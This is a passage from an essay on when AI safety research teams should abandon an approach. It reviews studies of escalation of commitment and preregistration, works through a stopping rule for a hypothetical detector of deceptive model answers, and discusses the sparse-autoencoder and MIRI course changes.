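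80,000 Hours' *Randomised experiment* concluded that people who are genuinely unsure about quitting a job probably should. That may be good advice for someone who wants to be happier. Levitt's study is some evidence that people wait too long when a decision affects mainly themselves, but it is very little evidence about when to give up a research agenda. His participants chose to visit his website and were undecided enough to let a coin toss help them decide, so they can't represent researchers who have never considered stopping. He also measured how people felt about their own lives, and a researcher could be much happier after leaving a tedious project that was about to work.

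### Tests of stopping rules

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of making people more responsive to bad news about a losing project. One of the three most effective was to set minimum targets and change course if results fell short. The other two were to make bad outcomes less threatening and to judge people on how they decided rather than on how things turned out. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* page records a failed replication concerning how people were judged, but FORRT lists no attempt to replicate the test of minimum targets.

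Setting a stopping rule in advance was less effective for the senior executives studied in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997). In the experiments, executives showed a strong bias toward continuing with new products that had failed. Better information did little to reduce this bias, and neither did asking executives to commit at launch to a stopping rule of their own. They interpreted new data in ways that made the product look more successful than it was. Executives who committed to an informed rule from an outside source distorted the data less and were less inclined to stay with a losing product.

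Boulding and colleagues thought that self-made rules failed because accurate rules are hard to define in a complex environment. AI safety research is at least as complex as a product launch, so their result is probably the better guide to it. The remedy is harder to copy in AI safety, because a company can base a rule on the sales of many earlier products, but nobody has a comparable record of research agendas. Unlike a real research team, the executives in the experiment also did not have years of their own work at stake.

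Another option is to let someone else make the later decision. *The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment* (Lee, Keil and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a task in which students had one minute to circle as many letter a's in a text as they could, with a cash reward for reaching a goal. Some students set their own goal, some received one, and some did no circling but took over from someone who had already failed. Everyone then decided how to split two more minutes between the old goal and a new task. In 31 matched sets of three students, those who had set the goal allotted it 71% of the two minutes, those who had received it 60%, and those who took over 51%. Only the difference between 71% and 51% was statistically significant.

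The students who persisted may not have been wrong, since the letters they had already circled counted toward the old goal. The experiment shows that newcomers are less attached to a goal, which makes it easier for them to drop a bad one but also easier to drop a good one. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, by Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, tested a similar separation in a working organisation and found conditional support for it. Lee and colleagues also cite earlier work on software projects, in which people who had started with specific goals were less willing to continue when the project ran into trouble. That favours precise criteria over a vague promise to review progress.

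### When a written plan is not enough

Scientists use Registered Reports in a related attempt to bind themselves in advance. A journal reviews the plan for a study and decides whether to publish it before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports. Researchers often use the format to repeat earlier studies, which might explain some of the gap, but leaving those out raised the 44% only to 50%, according to the preprint.

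Scheel and colleagues didn't assign researchers to one format or the other, so people may have used Registered Reports for ideas they already doubted. Still, it's hard to believe that psychologists' hypotheses are right 96% of the time.

Writing a plan may do much less without the journal's promise. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) matched 193 studies that had a plan posted beforehand, but no such promise, with similar studies that had no posted plan. On average, 69% of the results were positive in the studies with plans and 68% in those without. The studies with plans did have larger samples, typically 216 people instead of 116. The comparison isn't perfect, because van den Akker and colleagues counted all the hypotheses in a paper instead of only the first, and larger samples detect more real effects.

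These studies concern how scientists report single results, and a team can honestly report a failure and then carry on for years. But the difference between the two formats suggests that a funder could promise, before the work starts, to pay for six months of something else if the team stops on the agreed date. A team that expects to lose its salaries if it reports failure has a strong reason to find a success, and the promise would weaken that incentive. It would also make a bad outcome less threatening, which Simonson and Staw's results support. Dunegan and colleagues' findings did not support the somewhat similar idea of reducing the risk of project failure, so funders should test the promise before relying on it.

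### Working out a rule

Suppose the detector team thinks its approach has a 30% chance of being useful. It also thinks a useful approach would have a 70% chance of beating a simple baseline within nine months, and a useless one would have a 20% chance, through luck or a quirk of the test.

Out of 100 teams in this position, 30 have a useful approach, and 21 of those beat the baseline. Of the 70 teams with a useless approach, 14 beat it too. That leaves 65 teams without a result, and only 9 of them have a useful approach. For a team with no result, the chance that its approach is useful has therefore fallen to about 14%:

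(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.09 / 0.65 ≈ 0.14

A team that does beat the baseline can raise its estimate to 21 in 35, or 60%.

Whether 14% is low enough to stop depends on how bad each mistake would be. The team should stop if the chance is below

threshold = cost of continuing wrongly / (cost of continuing wrongly + cost of stopping wrongly)

Suppose the team could do 1 unit of good on its best alternative project. Continuing with the detector would do 5 units if the approach is useful and none if it is useless. Continuing with a useless approach therefore loses 1 unit and stopping a useful one loses 4, so the threshold for continuing is a 1/5, or 20%, chance that the approach is useful. A team that puts the chance at 14% should stop.

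If all 100 teams carried on, they would do 150 units of good. If they followed the rule, the 35 with a result would do 105 units and the 65 that switched would do 65, a total of 170. Of the 65 that switched, 9 would be giving up useful work and 56 would be giving up useless work.

Now suppose a useful detector would be worth 10 units instead of 5. Stopping wrongly then loses 9 units, the threshold for stopping drops to 10%, and a team at 14% should continue. The nine-month test can't be a reason to stop, because the team would continue whatever the result. The team needs a stricter test or a second date. If another nine months were just as informative and again produced nothing, the chance would fall to about 6%, and the team should stop.

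The threshold rises if somebody else would pursue the approach anyway. If continuing with a useful approach would add only 4 units because another group is working on it, the threshold is 25%.

A biased team can exploit all this without noticing. After nine disappointing months, it only has to decide that a working detector would be worth 10 units instead of 5, and the same evidence justifies another nine months. The values and probabilities therefore belong in the written rule, along with the date. For a project starting in November 2026, the rule might read:

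- *Condition:* By 31 July 2027, the detector catches at least 5 percentage points more deceptive answers than a linear probe, with no more false alarms, on three models the team didn't train. (A linear probe is a very simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity.)
- *Decision:* A research lead who didn't propose the project, and whose budget doesn't depend on it, decides whether the team has met the condition.
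- *Consequence:* If it hasn't, the team spends August writing up what it learned and starts other work in September.

The 5-point margin is arbitrary, but it is much easier to debate fairly in November than in July. An outsider should check the margin, the 70% and the 20%, for the same reasons that outside rules worked better for Boulding's executives.

### Decisions to stop in AI safety

Several AI safety groups have given up major lines of work in recent years, apparently without setting quitting criteria in advance. The clearest case is Google DeepMind's research on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, in the hope that each entry stands for a concept people can recognise. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on DeepMind's interpretability team tested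 whether sparse autoencoders helped to detect harmful intent in users' prompts when the prompts differed from the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which also need little compute. Because of this result and parallel work, the team gave lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders "for the moment".

The team had released a large public collection of sparse autoencoders the year before, so it had reasons to want a better result. It chose a practical task and a baseline that needed little compute, and it published the failure. It doesn't seem to have announced beforehand what result would make it stop. So a team can quit without a written criterion, at least when the test is clear and the researchers can move to other methods at the same employer. A nonprofit built around one method would have found quitting much harder.

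A criterion set in advance might have led to an earlier decision. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes sparse autoencoders as the field's hot topic for the previous year and a half, yet few researchers had rigorously compared them with standard baselines. The accompanying paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), found that simple methods could match them on several tasks. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both this paper and the DeepMind post, so the two results aren't fully independent.

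The decision may still turn out to be wrong. The *Takeaways* post itself says it is reasonable to continue with some more ambitious version of the method. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga calls the change of mood an overcorrection and mentions people who say the method doesn't work and imply that he should work on something else. If respected people's opinions can lead a field to take up a method, they can presumably also lead it to drop one.

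Later in 2025 the DeepMind team called its new approach pragmatic interpretability. The team planned to put less effort into reverse-engineering whole networks, choose problems that matter for safety, and judge methods by measurable progress on those problems. For exploratory work it recommended a time limit, followed by a check on a concrete task. This is close to a general policy of quitting criteria, although the researchers on each project still decide how much progress is enough.

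MIRI took longer to change course. At the end of 2020, it reported limited progress on the research its leaders had been most excited about since 2017. In January 2024, it announced that it would prioritize policy and communications over technical research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It doesn't appear to have said in 2017 what results would lead it to stop. A review date in 2020 with a rule for when to stop might have saved MIRI some of the next three years, or it might have forced a choice before MIRI had anything better to do.

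In March 2023 Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, closed its shared offices in Berkeley, used by many people working on AI safety. Its leaders had come to doubt whether the surrounding community was doing more good than harm, partly because the community had helped leading AI companies grow. There is no public sign that Lightcone set quitting criteria when it opened the offices. The obvious criteria, such as how many people came and whether they found the offices useful, would not have addressed this doubt.

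For comparison, the development charity Evidence Action ran No Lean Season, a programme that helped poor rural families in Bangladesh send someone away to find work in the hungry months before harvest. After small trials went well, the charity planned a randomised trial of the programme at a larger scale. That trial, in 2017, found that the programme hadn't led more people to migrate. Evidence Action tried to fix the problem, then ended the programme in 2019, also citing trouble with a local partner. Even with a planned trial and a clear result, stopping took more than a year, and the charity had other programmes to run, which must have made stopping easier.

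### How rules go wrong

A team can game its criterion by choosing a measure it is likely to pass. Sparse autoencoders were commonly judged by how well they reconstructed a model's activity. In an artificial test where the true features were known, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the features but accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activity. A team that had promised to quit if reconstruction was poor could have carried on without breaking its promise. A criterion should therefore use a task that somebody outside the team cares about.

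A low bar has much the same effect. Suppose the detector team picks a baseline so weak that a useless approach would beat it 60% of the time and a useful one 90% of the time. Beating it raises the chance that the approach is useful from 30% to only 39%. Funders can guard against this by asking each team how likely a useless approach would be to pass, and by counting how many of their grantees pass. If nearly all of them pass in a field where most research ideas fail, the bars are too low.

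People who favour long-term research have a stronger objection. Neural networks disappointed most AI researchers for decades before they became the basis of nearly all modern AI, and a nine-month rule would have ended that work many times. Setting a later date for slow work and a lower threshold for work that could be enormously valuable partly answers this objection. But any team doing slow work can claim to have the next neural network, so it should have to say what would look different in two years if it were on the right track. A theorist might name a smaller problem that the theory ought to solve by then. If nothing would look different, nobody can tell the project from a futile one, and a funder has to decide how many such projects it can afford.

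Work on an approach can also continue after most researchers leave it. A few who still believe in sparse autoencoders can go on improving them, using the published results of the failed test to see what to fix. But if every team uses the same baseline and the same date, one unlucky test could end the whole approach.

People with the most to lose may also reinterpret a rule when following it would mean stopping. The detector team might say in July that the baseline was unfair, or that a new version needs only a few more months. Sometimes they will be right, but each extension also gives a useless approach another chance to pass by luck. If it has a fresh 20% chance each time, two extensions raise its chance of surviving from 20% to 49%. The decision maker could allow one extension at most, and only for a reason that would have seemed good before the results came in, such as a computing cluster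 that broke down for two months.

Someone who wants the project to continue can still put pressure on whoever decides whether to stop. If the team publishes its quitting rule at the start, it will have to explain to funders and colleagues if it departs from the rule, so wanting their respect could become a reason to stop. Publishing the rule could also lead teams to choose safer projects or write vaguer rules. Nobody appears to have tested published quitting rules on AI safety teams. A funder that makes dozens of similar grants a year could do so by requiring them for a random half and checking which projects are still running two years later.
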